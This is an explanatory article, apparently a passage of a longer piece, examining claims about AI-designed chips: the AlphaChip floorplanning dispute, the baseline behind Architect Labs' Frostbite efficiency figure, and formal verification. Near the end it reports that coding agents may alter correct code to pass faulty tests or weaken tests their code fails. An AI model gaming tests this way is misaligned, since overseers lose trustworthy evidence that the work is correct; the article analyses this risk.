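Google's researchers were right that pre-training matters. It made the wires on BlackParrot 22% shorter, and AlphaChip could not finish the largest design without it, so the 2023 study underestimated the method. But the commercial tool and the human experts beat pre-trained AlphaChip on all four designs, and annealing beat it on three.

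The methods differed even more in how much computing they used. Pre-trained AlphaChip took between 55 and 189 hours on these designs, using 8 graphics chips and 576 processor threads. Annealing took about 10 or 11 hours on 80 threads. The Cadence tool took between a minute and a little over an hour.

Annealing beat AlphaChip by 11% on BlackParrot on the score that both methods optimize, but the other three designs were close. Annealing was ahead by 1.4% on Ariane and 2% on the four copies, while AlphaChip was ahead by about 1% on MemPool. Much of AlphaChip's disadvantage in wire length against annealing on the two Ariane designs therefore comes from how the score weights its goals, and a company could change those weights.

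The second test also weakened one of the critics' own findings. In 2023, giving AlphaChip position data from commercial software had shortened the wires on Ariane by 7 to 10%. With the newer code and a different version of Ariane, the layouts were just as good without that data.

The link between score and chip quality was a little stronger than before, but still poor for timing. For any two of 30 layouts, the one with the better score had shorter wires about 70% of the time and lower power 66% of the time. It had less total lateness (how late slow signals arrive, added up over the whole circuit) only about 55% of the time. Goldie and colleagues had pointed out that the 2023 study left out layouts with poor scores. That objection is fair for both studies, because any score looks less informative when researchers compare only good layouts.

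AlphaChip may well do better at Google than anywhere else, but nobody outside the company can measure by how much. Google had pre-trained the released network on TPU blocks, and the San Diego group tested it on general-purpose processors. Inside Google, AlphaChip works on new TPU blocks that may closely resemble those it was trained on. Markov cites a follow-up study by Google's researchers in which pre-training on earlier versions of the same design improved the layouts slightly, while pre-training on a variety of TPU blocks only made the method faster. Cheng and colleagues tried to create such training material by flipping Ariane and moving its outer connections, but they saw none of the fivefold speed-up that Google had reported. On a larger design, training failed when they used more than four variants.

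### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Cheng and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no published study in which outsiders had reproduced the original claims. Other researchers have repeated the San Diego group's annealing results. For a news story on the dispute, Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results showing AlphaChip's performance but did not receive them.

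Research on floorplanning has continued in several directions. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* keeps reinforcement learning but derives the reward from layouts by human experts, who consider factors that AlphaChip's formula leaves out, such as power delivery. *Chip Placement with Diffusion Models* replaces reinforcement learning with the technique behind image generators. Its network learns from artificial circuits and can then place a real one without further training. *RollPlace* (2026) uses Monte Carlo rollouts, a form of search that tries many ways of completing a partial layout before choosing the next move.

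Learning-based methods have not yet replaced the older ones. Markov cites a 2024 comparison by researchers in China, who tested seven placement methods on 20 circuits and measured the finished chips. The learning-based methods performed worse than RePlAce and two programs that use related mathematics.

Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025, with Goldie as chief executive. Sequoia Capital's *Ricursive Intelligence* describes a "designless" service in which customers choose the trade-offs they want and receive a design ready to manufacture. The company also expects better chips and better AI models to speed up each other's development. TrustMeBro's *How Ricursive Intelligence raised $335M at a $4B valuation* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story, attributes investors' interest to the founders' reputation, which rests largely on AlphaChip. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive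 Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* credits them with using AI to design four generations of TPUs and cutting floorplanning from months to hours. Sequoia is an investor in the company, so neither the money nor the praise is evidence about the method.

### Why the baseline matters so much

The lesson that sceptics draw applies to any AI-designed circuit: a published gain depends on the baseline, the design or method it is measured against. The annealing layout of BlackParrot in the second San Diego study shows how far the choice can change the result. Its wires were

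- 36% shorter than those of AlphaChip from scratch
- 18% shorter than those of pre-trained AlphaChip
- 8% longer than those of RePlAce
- 11% longer than those of the human expert
- 19% longer than those of the Cadence tool

A company could truthfully report any one of these figures, but two would make annealing look like a breakthrough and three would make it look outdated.

Baselines also go out of date. The Nature paper used a version of RePlAce that its developers retired in January 2021. A 2024 version came within 2% of pre-trained AlphaChip on Google's Ariane and produced wires about a quarter shorter on BlackParrot. Goldie and colleagues reasonably object to judging a 2020 method by software released years later. The release date made little difference for the Cadence tool, though. The San Diego group also ran two releases that were available before the Nature paper, and their wires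 on another 7-nanometre version of Ariane were only 4 or 5% longer than those from the release in the main comparison.

The comparison also depends on how much effort researchers put into each method, and people naturally spend more time tuning their own than a rival's. Google's researchers gave annealing fewer kinds of moves than it could have used, and the San Diego group at first left out AlphaChip's pre-training, so both rival methods looked worse than they were.

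Picking the best of several runs can produce an apparent improvement by chance. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same small design. Total lateness averaged 160 nanoseconds, but ranged from 60 in the best run to 355 in the worst. A team that compared its best run with the average run of an equally good method would report a 63% improvement. Gains reported by AI agents that try hundreds of variants of a circuit may also be due to chance, unless someone retests the best variant on new programs or with more realistic tools.

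The surest protection is to let others rerun the test. The San Diego group published its code, its scripts and the 7-nanometre version of Ariane, so anyone with the right software can check its results. The dispute over AlphaChip lasted so long mainly because Google's strongest evidence came from TPU blocks it would not share, while its critics' evidence came from circuits that Google considered unrepresentative.

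Sceptics can take this argument too far. A weak baseline makes a gain uncertain but doesn't make the new method useless, and a company with confidential designs may have good evidence that it can't publish. Chip design also has few good public tests. Fully open designs typically use processes of 28 nanometres or older, as Goldie and colleagues point out, so a researcher who insists on open tests may learn little about modern chips.

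### What the use of AlphaChip in real chips proves

Google has manufactured chips with AlphaChip's layouts since 2020. Goldie and colleagues count 10 layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor. They write that each new TPU used the method for a larger share of its blocks, and that the method outperformed human experts by a growing margin. The chip company MediaTek has also extended the method for its own designs.

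This record counters the suspicion that the method works only in a paper. The layouts passed the checks required of any real chip, and TPU engineers, who have little reason to take risks, kept choosing them. Markov suggests that Google may have been "dogfooding", or using its own tools even when they are inferior, on blocks where a worse layout does no harm. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and matters far more to Google than a research paper. Their account is more convincing for the later chips, because a company might use a weak tool on ten unimportant blocks for publicity but would have less reason to increase that number in two further generations.

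Production use can't show that AlphaChip was the best tool available. Google did not manufacture a comparison TPU with layouts from annealing or commercial tools, so nobody knows how such a chip would have performed. The number of AlphaChip layouts also doesn't show how many blocks each chip had in total, how important the chosen blocks were, or how much power and time the layouts saved. AlphaChip could have been good enough for Google and still worse than a cheaper method available at the time. AMD's decision to manufacture some of OpenAI's circuit changes has the same limit as evidence, although the baseline there was strong.

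### Questions to ask of an AI-designed chip

- **What is the baseline?** It should have a name, a version and settings, and a specialist should agree that it is among the best available. Architect Labs has not named the core it compared Frostbite with.
- **How much effort did each side get?** This includes computing time, staff time and the number of attempts. A result from a single run needs repeating, and the best of many runs needs a fresh test.
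- **Did the AI improve the quantity in the headline, or a stand-in for it?** If it worked on an estimate, somebody has to show that better estimates lead to better chips.
- **Had the AI already seen the test?** Practice on earlier versions of the same design is legitimate, but the results may not carry over to other designs.
- **Can outsiders rerun the comparison?** They need the circuits, the test programs and the scripts as well as the AI system.
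- **If the design is in a product, how much of the product did the AI design?** It also helps to know what the company would have used without it.

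## What the 4.59-fold efficiency figure measures

Architect Labs compared one Frostbite quad with one conventional processor core. Faisal describes the conventional core as an in-order, dual-issue design, which can start two instructions per cycle. Architect Labs doesn't name the core, citing legal reasons, but calls it "silicon-proven", meaning it has been manufactured, while Frostbite's figures are pre-silicon.

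| Programs | Frostbite's performance per watt (reference core = 1) |
|---|---|
| All 25 | 4.59 |
| The 10 in the search set, which the agents tuned on | 6.02 |
| The 15 in the held-out set | 3.83 |
| 2D convolution (held-out) | 23.12 |
| Fibonacci (held-out) | 1.15 |

The ratios also show how much energy Frostbite needs: about 4% of the reference core's for convolution, but 87% for Fibonacci.

Convolution slides a small grid of weights over an image. Each output pixel is an independent sum of products, and neighbouring pixels are computed from much of the same data. The recursive Fibonacci program also has plenty of independent work, but each piece is little more than a comparison and an addition. Creating and rewriting nodes for these small pieces probably uses up most of the energy that Frostbite saves elsewhere.

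### How 25 results become one number

The averages are geometric means, calculated by multiplying the 25 ratios together and taking the 25th root. An ordinary average can favor a different chip depending on which one is the baseline. Suppose chip A is four times as efficient as chip B on one program and a quarter as efficient on another. With B as the baseline, the ordinary average of 4 and 0.25 is 2.125, so A looks about twice as efficient. With A as the baseline, the ratios are 0.25 and 4, so B looks about twice as efficient. The geometric mean is √(4 × 0.25) = 1 either way.

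The headline follows from the averages of the two sets:

(6.02^10 × 3.83^15)^(1/25) = 4.59

This confirms the company's arithmetic but not its measurements. Doubling the result on any one of the 25 programs raises the overall average by only 2.8%, so a single program has little effect on the headline figure.

The held-out average is more sensitive because it covers fewer programs. Without convolution it falls to

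(3.83^15 / 23.12)^(1/14) = 3.37

and the average of the remaining 24 programs falls to 4.29. It would be unfair to remove only a good result, though. Without Fibonacci the held-out average rises to 4.17, and without either program it is 3.66.

Fifteen programs are also a small sample of what people run on processors. If they were a random sample, two results as far apart as 23.12 and 1.15 would alone make the 95% confidence interval for the true average at least as wide as 2.8 to 5.3. But people chose these programs deliberately, so the real uncertainty is harder to state.

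A user's total energy use would not fall by the geometric mean either. Suppose the reference core uses 1 joule on convolution and 1 joule on Fibonacci. Frostbite would use 1/23.12 + 1/1.15 = 0.91 joules instead of 2, a 2.2-fold saving, while the geometric mean of the two ratios is 5.2. The saving is smaller because the programs that gain least account for most of the remaining energy. If the reference core used equal energy on each of the 25 programs, the published results would allow a total saving of at most 4.1-fold, or 3.4-fold on the held-out programs alone.

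### Why the held-out programs did worse

The drop from 6.02 to 3.83 looks like the usual result of tuning a design on one set of programs and testing it on another, but some of it may come from the mix of programs in each set. Programs with many independent pieces, which should suit Frostbite well, make up three of the 10 in the search set but only three of the 15 in the held-out set.

However, several held-out programs closely resemble programs the agents had tuned on. Software often computes a convolution as a matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication was in the search set. Quicksort and merge sort both divide a list and sort the parts. The 3.83 figure is therefore evidence that the design works on other small, self-contained programs, but much weaker evidence that it would work on a database or a web browser.

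Five of the 15 joined the set late, although the announcement's summary calls all 25 programs "initially chosen". Adding programs late lets a team pick ones it expects to do well. But two of the five look poorly suited to Frostbite, because the Kalman filter is a long sequential chain and LZ4 branches on its data.

The five added programs could have raised or lowered the headline figure. If they averaged 6, the original ten held-out programs averaged only 3.1. If they averaged 2, the original ten averaged 5.3. Separate averages for the two groups would show which happened.

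### The speed and power behind the ratio

A chip can double its performance per watt by doing twice the work with the same power or the same work with half the power. PC Format also reports 8.77 times the performance per unit of area, so we can tell these cases apart if we know the areas. Faisal gives 0.792 square millimetres for the quad and 0.895 for the reference core.

Before combining these numbers, it's worth checking that they belong together. Faisal presents the 8.77 alongside the results for the 25 programs and the two areas, but does not say outright that it is an average over the same programs or that it uses those areas. If both are true, then

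speed = 8.77 × 0.792 / 0.895 ≈ 7.8 times the reference core

power = 7.8 / 4.59 ≈ 1.7 times the reference core

Geometric means can be multiplied and divided in this way without error. If the 8.77 figure applied only to the search set, the power ratio for those programs would be 1.3, and if it applied only to the held-out set, the ratio would be 2.0.

Frostbite's efficiency lead comes from its speed. It draws more power than the reference core but finishes in about an eighth of the time, so it uses less total energy. That suits battery-powered devices, but it suits devices with limited cooling less well unless they run Frostbite more slowly.

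By the same numbers, a tile with its share of the L3 memory takes up 0.198 square millimetres, 22% of the reference core's area, yet averages 1.9 times that core's speed. This is possible if one rewrite does the work of several ordinary instructions, but it is difficult for such a small circuit, and more so if the reference core ran at a higher clock rate.

If Frostbite used 1.7 times the reference core's power on convolution, as it did on average, it ran the program about 39 times as fast as that core, or nearly ten times as fast per tile. Suppose the reference core completes one instruction per cycle and needs five for each step of the convolution sum: two to load the numbers, one to multiply, one to add and one to manage the loop. A tile at the same clock rate would then have to complete about two steps per cycle. Either the tiles have hardware for doing several multiplications at once,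 or the reference core ran the program inefficiently.

### A modest rival, and four tiles against one core

Critics most often object to the comparison core, a modest design that no one would choose for speed. Frostbite's speed advantage would be smaller against a large out-of-order core.

Frostbite's advantage in performance per watt might be larger against an out-of-order core. If such a core were three times as fast as the reference core and used five times the power, it would do 0.6 times as much work per joule. Frostbite would be only 2.6 times as fast as this core but 7.7 times as efficient. Architect Labs can therefore fairly say that a small in-order core is a demanding baseline for performance per watt, its headline measure.

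But in-order cores also differ in efficiency, and the unnamed reference core could be an inefficient one. If a better design did twice as much work per joule, Frostbite's lead would fall to 2.3-fold overall and 1.9-fold on the held-out programs. A core would have to be 3.83 times as efficient as the reference core to match Frostbite on the held-out programs, but only 15% more efficient to match it on Fibonacci.

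An earlier startup shows what readers can find out when they know the rival. Soft Machines promised large efficiency gains from a design called VISC, and published comparisons with chips from Arm's partners, Apple and Intel. AnandTech's *Examining Soft Machines' Architecture* looked up each one:

- The Arm Cortex-A72 results came from a chip in an Amazon Fire TV, made on a 28-nanometre process, although a 16-nanometre version was available in a Huawei phone.
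- The figures for Apple's A9X came from the smaller A9, on the assumption that the two used similar power.
- Intel's Skylake results came from a mid-range processor in a Dell laptop, which was far from the most efficient chip in its family.

AnandTech could raise these objections only because Soft Machines had named the chips. The processor compared with Frostbite is unnamed, so nobody can raise similar objections or check that its figures come from a comparable manufacturing process. The floorplanning dispute also depended on how well each side had set up the other's method, but the methods in that dispute were named.

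The comparison also set four Frostbite tiles against one reference core, which matters for speed but hardly at all for efficiency. Four reference cores would do at most four times the work of one while using four times the power and area, so their performance per watt and per unit of area would be no better. Frostbite's speed advantage would drop from 7.8-fold to 1.9-fold on programs that divide perfectly among the four cores, and by less on others.

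One exception is that four cores can save energy by sharing a job and running slowly at a lower voltage. If they lowered their voltage by a fifth, each operation would take 64% as much energy, and Frostbite's lead would fall from 4.59-fold to 2.9-fold. Frostbite could also lower its voltage, so a fair test would compare the two designs at equal speed.

### Vector instructions and compiler settings

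EvoBench, a benchmarking project, compared 55 processor families from 1989 to 2025 on 24 short numerical loops from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Some loops benefit mainly from wide vector units, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Others branch often or need each result to compute the next, so only shorter delays, better branch prediction and more instruction reordering help.

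Frostbite's test programs show the same division. Vector instructions should help the reference core with matrix multiplication, ChaCha20 and the Fourier transform in the search set, and with convolution, principal component analysis and k-means clustering in the held-out set. They would do little for Huffman coding or the biquad filter. If they made the reference core four times as efficient on convolution alone, the convolution result would fall from 23.12 to 5.8, and the held-out average would fall to 3.5.

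Neither Faisal nor TechSpot mentions a vector unit in the reference core. Architect Labs could reply that many small cores don't have one, since it takes up area and uses some power even when idle. That reply would be weaker if Frostbite's tiles had similar hardware.

Compiler settings affect every program. The agents could revise Frostbite's compiler while they tuned the chip. The reference core's compiler is unlikely to have had the same attention, though it probably needed less, because conventional compilers have had decades of work. Better settings might gain the reference core 10%. If someone forgot to switch on optimisation, however, the core could be running several times too slowly, which would explain most of Frostbite's lead. That would be an elementary mistake, and publishing the settings would rule it out.

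### Small programs

The Fourier transform, radix sort and LU solve follow SPLASH-2, a set of programs from the 1990s for testing parallel computers, but at 1/64 of the regular size. Architect Labs says the regular sizes are unsuitable for exploratory work, which is reasonable because detailed simulation is slow and the agents had to test many versions of the design.

The smaller sizes change what the test measures. SPLASH-2's recommended Fourier transform has 65,536 points of 16 bytes each, or 1 megabyte in total. If the company started from that size, its version has 1,024 points and takes up 16 kilobytes. By Horowitz's estimates, a fetch from a 1-megabyte memory takes about ten times as much energy as one from an 8-kilobyte memory, and the reduced program avoids most of that extra energy.

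Both machines benefit from this, so the ratio may change less than the energy use does. Frostbite is probably still more efficient. A conventional core has caches meant for larger programs, and they take up area and leak power whether or not a program needs them. The reference core seems to have a lot of cache, since it is about 180 times as large as VerCore, which has none. Starting two instructions per cycle takes more logic than VerCore has, but nowhere near 180 times as much.

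If half of the reference core's area is cache that the small programs don't use, removing that cache would cut Frostbite's lead in performance per area from 8.8-fold to 4.4-fold. The effect on performance per watt would be smaller, because idle memory uses leakage power but no switching power.

At full size, a net may also be too large for the memories on the tiles and spill into slower ones. How much efficiency Frostbite would lose depends on how well its compiler keeps related nodes together, which can't be tested with small programs.

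### Clock rate and modelled power

Faisal does not say whether the results used Frostbite's 800 MHz from synthesis or its 500 MHz from the final layout. If they used 800 MHz, correcting to 500 MHz would make Frostbite 4.9 times as fast as the reference core instead of 7.8, and would lower its performance per area from 8.77 to 5.5.

Performance per watt would change much less, because a slower clock also reduces power. The remaining change comes from leakage, which continues for as long as the program runs. Running 1.6 times as long would raise the energy per program by 6% if leakage made up 10% of the power at 800 MHz, and by 18% if it made up 30%. No correction is needed if the company had already used 500 MHz.

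The power model is a separate source of error. Engineers normally build one by simulating a program on the circuit, counting how often each wire switches, and combining the counts with the wires' capacitance, the voltage and the expected leakage. PC Format reproduces an Architect Labs chart breaking down energy use, so the company's model evidently treats the parts of the chip separately.

A mistake in the voltage would matter most. If Frostbite were modeled at a voltage 10% lower than the reference core's, it would look 23% more efficient for that reason alone. Idle tiles are another likely source of error, since a tile that powers down still leaks a little power and uses energy to wake up. Wires could also cause error if the power estimate came from synthesis, because their lengths would have been estimated rather than taken from the layout.

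Errors that affect both designs equally cancel out. If the same software underestimated both designs' power by 20%, the ratio would still be 4.59. It therefore matters whether the two sets of power figures come from the same kind of model.

Architect Labs' earlier Redwood comparison lacked that protection. R&D World reports that the company projected 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano with about 47% less power, or 3.3 times the performance per watt. It had measured Redwood on an FPGA, used those measurements to estimate a version on Samsung's 8-nanometre process, and compared that estimate with measurements of a real Jetson. An estimate of this kind can easily omit power losses that occur in real hardware.

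### How far the doubts could move the result

An error changes the headline figure by its full amount if it affects every program, and by less if it affects only a few. The table applies each possible error separately, at a size chosen for illustration.

| Assumption | All 25 programs | Held-out 15 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.59 | 3.83 |
| Better compiler settings make the reference core 10% more efficient everywhere | 4.17 | 3.48 |
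| Vector instructions double its efficiency on the six programs named above | 3.89 | 3.33 |
| Frostbite's advantage halves on the three shrunken programs at full size | 4.22 | 3.49 |
| The results used 800 MHz and leakage was 10% of power | 4.33 | 3.61 |
| Frostbite really uses 25% more power than the model predicts | 3.67 | 3.06 |
| All five together | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Together these errors would cut the lead roughly in half. The remaining 2.1-fold gain would still be a very good result, worth at least two generations of manufacturing, each of which typically reduces power by 25 to 30% at the same speed.

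For now, an efficiency advantage of two to four times over a small in-order core, on small programs, seems a more reasonable expectation than 4.59. That range is a judgement from incomplete figures, and any one of the errors could be larger than assumed here. A more efficient reference core would lower every number in the table, and if the one used was a poor choice, the true advantage could be less than twofold.

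### A comparison that would settle it

Architect Labs could remove much of the doubt before manufacturing anything. If it can't name its commercial rival, it can add open-source cores to the comparison, since anyone may use their RTL. Two candidates are CVA6, an in-order core with a dual-issue version, and the XuanTie C910, which is out-of-order. The company could run both through the same synthesis, layout and power software as Frostbite, on the same process, and publish the voltages, cache sizes and compiler settings. A specialist in each core should choose its settings and write any vector code.

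The test should also run the programs at full size and report the time and energy for each at several voltages. Readers could then compare the designs at equal speed and calculate an average for the programs they care about. The planned public FPGA version could supply cycle counts for the larger programs if its memory has realistic delays.

Processor companies do publish comparisons with named rivals. *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (Uko, 2026) describes Arm's comparison of its server chip with AMD's EPYC 9755 on seven AI-agent workloads, using a method Arm developed with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI. Arm's chip was 20% faster on average, and a modelled rack of servers using it delivered nearly twice the performance. Although Arm and its partners developed the method, AMD can dispute the result because its chip is named, and buyers can see how much of the advantage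 depends on the rack model.

Only measurements on manufactured chips can confirm or refute the power figure. Engineers would run the same programs on Frostbite and its rivals and measure the energy each chip uses, including the energy used for memory. The Kalman filter, Huffman coding and LZ4 would be especially informative, because they offer a quad little parallel work and may benefit from an out-of-order core's extra circuits. According to Faisal, Architect Labs expects to need several tape-outs to match its models to silicon.

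## How an AI-designed processor is checked

Frostbite could still be a useful chip if its efficiency estimate were 20% too high, but a single logic error could make it unsaleable. Agents that design processors with little supervision therefore also have to find their own mistakes.

### What one faulty table cost Intel

A software company can send out a fix within hours, but a chip company has to correct the layout, wait for the factory to make new chips and replace the ones it has already sold.

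Intel's original Pentium processor is the best-known case. To divide two numbers, it looked up each new digit of the answer in a table on the chip. Five cells that should have contained a 2 contained a 0. Most divisions never used these cells, but those that did could go wrong in the fifth digit. For example, 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 is 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed the problem in 1994 during calculations with prime numbers. Intel estimated that only one random division in 9 billion would be wrong, and at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. After a public outcry, it offered everyone a new chip and took a charge of $475 million.

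Random tests seldom find very rare errors. The agent generated 918,000 tests. If Verkor's floating-point adder had got one random addition in 9 billion wrong, that many random tests would have had about one chance in 10,000 of finding the fault.

### Looking for an error in a small arbiter

An arbiter is a circuit that decides which of several units may use a shared part. Suppose tiles A and B share a memory that can serve only one of them per clock cycle, and A normally has priority. To keep B from waiting forever, the arbiter counts how many cycles in a row B requests the memory but doesn't get it. After eight such cycles, B should get priority.

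Now suppose the designer added the rule that lets B in but forgot to keep A out in the same cycle:

| Cycle | Tiles asking | B's losses so far | Tiles given access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0 | A |
| 2 | A and B | 1 | A |
| ... | A and B | ... | A |
| 8 | A and B | 7 | A |
| 9 | A and B | 8 | A and B |

In cycle 9 both tiles use the memory at once and may corrupt its contents.

**Simulation** runs the circuit on chosen or random inputs. If each tile makes a request at random in half of all cycles, both make one in a quarter of them. The error needs nine such cycles in a row, and the probability that any given nine cycles qualify is (1/4)^9, or 1 in 262,144. A random test of 10,000 cycles has about a 3% chance of finding the error. An engineer could write a test for this case, but would have to think of it first.

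**Coverage** measures how much of the design the tests have exercised. If the arbiter has 20 lines of code and the tests run all of them except the one that lets B in after eight losses, line coverage is 95%. The line they missed is the faulty one. But full coverage would not prove that the arbiter works. In another test, A might stop requesting access just as B's count reaches eight. The remaining line then runs, B alone gets access, and coverage reaches 100%, but the test passes despite the error. Line coverage also counts lines that ran when nothing checked their results.

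**Equivalence checking** proves that two versions of a circuit give the same outputs for all inputs. OpenAI's models relied on it when they rewrote AMD's circuits. It would confirm that a smaller arbiter behaves exactly like the old one, including in cycle 9.

**Formal verification** compares an implementation with a specification, according to an MIT course. The specification here could be the single property that the arbiter never gives both tiles access. There are 36 cases, because B's count has nine possible values and the two tiles' requests have four possible combinations. The software checks them all and returns the nine cycles in the table as a counterexample.

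Some proofs are bounded, which means they cover only a limited number of cycles after the circuit starts. Catching this error takes a bound of at least nine cycles. An unbounded proof covers any running time, usually by induction, which shows that the property holds at the start and that, if it has held up to some cycle, it also holds in the next. ZipCPU (2020) needs only 8 to 18 steps for such a proof of its author's own processor, depending on the configuration.

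Large circuits are much harder to check. Verkor's adder has 586 one-bit registers, so it has up to 2^586 states. Formal tools reason about huge groups of states at once, but they often fail to finish on large designs. Synopsys, which sells such tools, acknowledges this in *Formal ISA Verification for Custom-designed Processors*. Engineers therefore tend to prove certain properties of selected blocks and simulate the rest.

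A proof can also miss flaws that the specification doesn't rule out. For example, an arbiter that never gives any tile access satisfies the property above, so the software would prove it correct. The specification needs a second property, such as "a tile that keeps requesting access gets it within nine cycles". The proof of that property assumes that tiles keep requesting access until they get it, so it doesn't apply if a tile can power down in the middle of a request.

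Whole industries can leave a property out of their specifications. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that reads secret data by measuring how long a processor takes to fetch from memory. The instruction manuals did not specify timing, so a processor could leak passwords while following its manual.

### Writing a specification for a new kind of machine

Frostbite had no existing simulator to serve as a reference, as Spike did for VerCore, so Architect Labs needed a specification of its own.

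Ordinary prose makes a poor specification. For example, "An idle tile takes work from a busy neighbour" doesn't specify which piece of work the tile takes, what happens if two idle tiles request work at the same moment, or whether a tile may switch off while a neighbour is handing it work. Two agents could interpret the sentence differently and each write code that is correct under its own interpretation. Architect Labs wrote Arcmodel, its model of the whole system, in the specification language ASL to avoid such gaps.

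Arm has an unrelated language that is also abbreviated ASL. According to Reid's *Arm Architecture Specification Language (ASL)*, for its first 20 to 25 years Arm wrote specifications after the processors, to document what its engineers had built. Arm's ASL grew out of the informal code in its manuals, which Arm had to correct along the way. Arm now writes and tests its specifications before implementation starts. Arcmodel also needs testing, because an error in it would spread to every circuit that agents check against it.

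Faisal does not describe how the company compares the RTL with Arcmodel. Engineers usually run the same program on the model and on the simulated circuit, and compare the two after each instruction. That would not work directly for Frostbite, because its tiles can correctly rewrite active pairs in a different order from the model.

Interaction nets avoid this problem because the order of rewrites affects neither the answer nor the number of rewrites. The five-queens search should therefore take 3,183 interactions on one tile or on four. If a tile lost an active pair while passing it on, or two tiles rewrote the same pair, the answer or the count would almost certainly change. Ordinary multicore chips lack such a simple test because the number of instructions they run can vary from run to run as cores wait for one another.

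This test would miss an error in a rewrite rule if every tile made the same mistake. But comparing Frostbite's answers with those of the IVM, the Vine developers' program for ordinary computers, would check the chip against software from outside Architect Labs. This would serve some of the same purpose as Spike, although a wrong answer at the end of a long program gives little indication of where the fault is.

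### What the company has shown so far

Architect Labs describes Frostbite as "verified end-to-end" by its AI systems. The phrase leaves open which properties the agents proved and which they only tested, and neither Faisal nor TechSpot lists any. For a machine of this kind, the most useful proofs would establish that

- every rewrite follows the rule for its pair and leaves no wire with a loose end
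- tiles that rewrite neighbouring pairs never overwrite each other's changes
- tiles never lose or repeat work when they pass it on, even if one of them is powering down
- the chip never reuses the memory of a node that a wire still leads to
- as long as active pairs and free memory remain, some tile eventually rewrites a pair.

In some respects, Frostbite should be easier to verify than a large multicore processor. Rewrites are local, and the design has no reordering circuits or coherence protocols, both common sources of errors. Work sharing and powering down are riskier because their outcomes can depend on what several tiles do within a few cycles of each other.

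*Redwood* (2026) gives more detail about the company's earlier accelerator. It reports that the AI system wrote the test environments and formal proofs as well as the circuits. Every block reached 95% coverage through commercial tools, the company's own formal engine and hardware tests combined. When the specification changed, the system could re-verify the design and load it onto the FPGA in under 48 hours.

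The FPGA version ran Llama and Qwen language models with billions of parameters. Each word of output takes billions of operations, so this is good evidence that the main parts of the design work together. It is weaker evidence that the design has no rare arithmetic errors, because small inaccuracies have little effect on a language model's output. A multiplier that sometimes got the last digit wrong might not change a single word.

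How reassuring 95% is depends on what the tools counted, which could be lines of code, branches, circuit states or situations in the specification. The paper's abstract does not specify. If a block had 20,000 of these items, the tests and proofs would have left 1,000 uncovered. Human teams usually aim for close to 100% before tape-out, and someone has to justify each exception. Architect Labs can reload an FPGA whenever it finds a mistake, so 95% was a reasonable place to stop for Redwood, though it would be low for a chip about to go to the factory.

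### Whether agents can check their own work

A valid proof holds whether a person or a language model designed the circuit, and this is the best reason to trust AI-written hardware. The blog devtake argues that an agent's ability to write RTL is useful, but its ability to prove the absence of a one-in-a-billion fault is what saves a company from a recall.

Agents might even raise the standard of verification. Engineers leave much of a processor unproved because the work is so laborious. ZipCPU's designer could in theory repeat the proof for other people's processors, but would first have to understand them more deeply than their own designers did. The hard part is finding helper properties, which are facts about the inside of the circuit that make the main proof possible. An agent can try thousands of them with little effort.

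Human experts have already shown how complete such a proof can be. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) verified a RISC-V processor with CHERI, an extension that attaches permissions to memory addresses so that a program can't reach data it isn't allowed to use. They checked the processor against a specification in Sail, a language for describing precisely what each instruction does. Design And Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* explains that, for any stream of instructions, the processor performs the same memory operations as the specification. The researchers built this unbounded proof up from simple properties to complex ones. In *COSMIC verification*, Ploix and van der Maas (2026) describe end-to-end proofs for a CHERI version of CVA6, a larger core. A proof like this for Frostbite would be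 more convincing than any coverage figure.

The main objection is that an agent may misunderstand the job and write that misunderstanding into the specification. For example, if the brief for the arbiter mentions only that A has priority, an agent might conclude that A always goes first, leave out B's count and write the property "whenever A requests access, A gets it". The proof would succeed even though B could wait forever.

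Suppose, for illustration, that the agent that writes the RTL misreads 1% of 2,000 requirements, or 20. A separate checker with an independent 1% chance of making each of the same mistakes would miss 0.2 of them on average. If the checker is a copy of the same language model and repeats half of the mistakes, it would miss 10.

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported running a million tests on 27 versions of a program that students had written separately from one specification. In 1,255 of the tests, at least two versions failed together, far more often than independent mistakes would explain. The students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, even though they had much less in common than two copies of one language model do.

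More rounds of checking do not necessarily help either. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a controlled study of agents that write Verilog, a common language for RTL. Agents in a loosely organised loop could do worse than a model that answered one careful prompt in a single pass. One possible reason is that an agent with a faulty test will change correct code until the test passes. An agent allowed to edit the tests can also weaken a test that its code fails. Chip companies commonly give design and verification to different people, partly to avoid these problems, and agents need at least the same separation.

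On balance, proofs by agents deserve as much trust as proofs by people when someone else controls the specification. If the same agents write the circuit, the specification and the tests, a clean result rules out mainly careless mistakes.

### Code that people did not write

Even a correct design may need repairs or changes later, which will be difficult if engineers can't follow the code. OpenAI has already accepted some of this risk in the software for Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño's kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations, resemble assembly language, in which programmers spell out individual machine instructions. Some are about 3,000 lines long. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote some of them without help from the company's kernel engineers.

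According to Jon Peddie Research, some AI-written parts ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the existing human-written versions. OpenAI guards against errors with correctness checks and a custom sanitizer, a tool that looks for faults while a program runs. If a kernel is still faulty, OpenAI can go back to a slower one the same day.

A chip company has no such fallback. When a new chip gives a wrong answer, engineers have to trace it back to the circuit that caused it, often while observing only a few signals. They need to know what each part is supposed to do. Architect Labs' staff learned about some of Frostbite's features only when they examined the finished design, so they might have to rely on the agents to find a fault as well.

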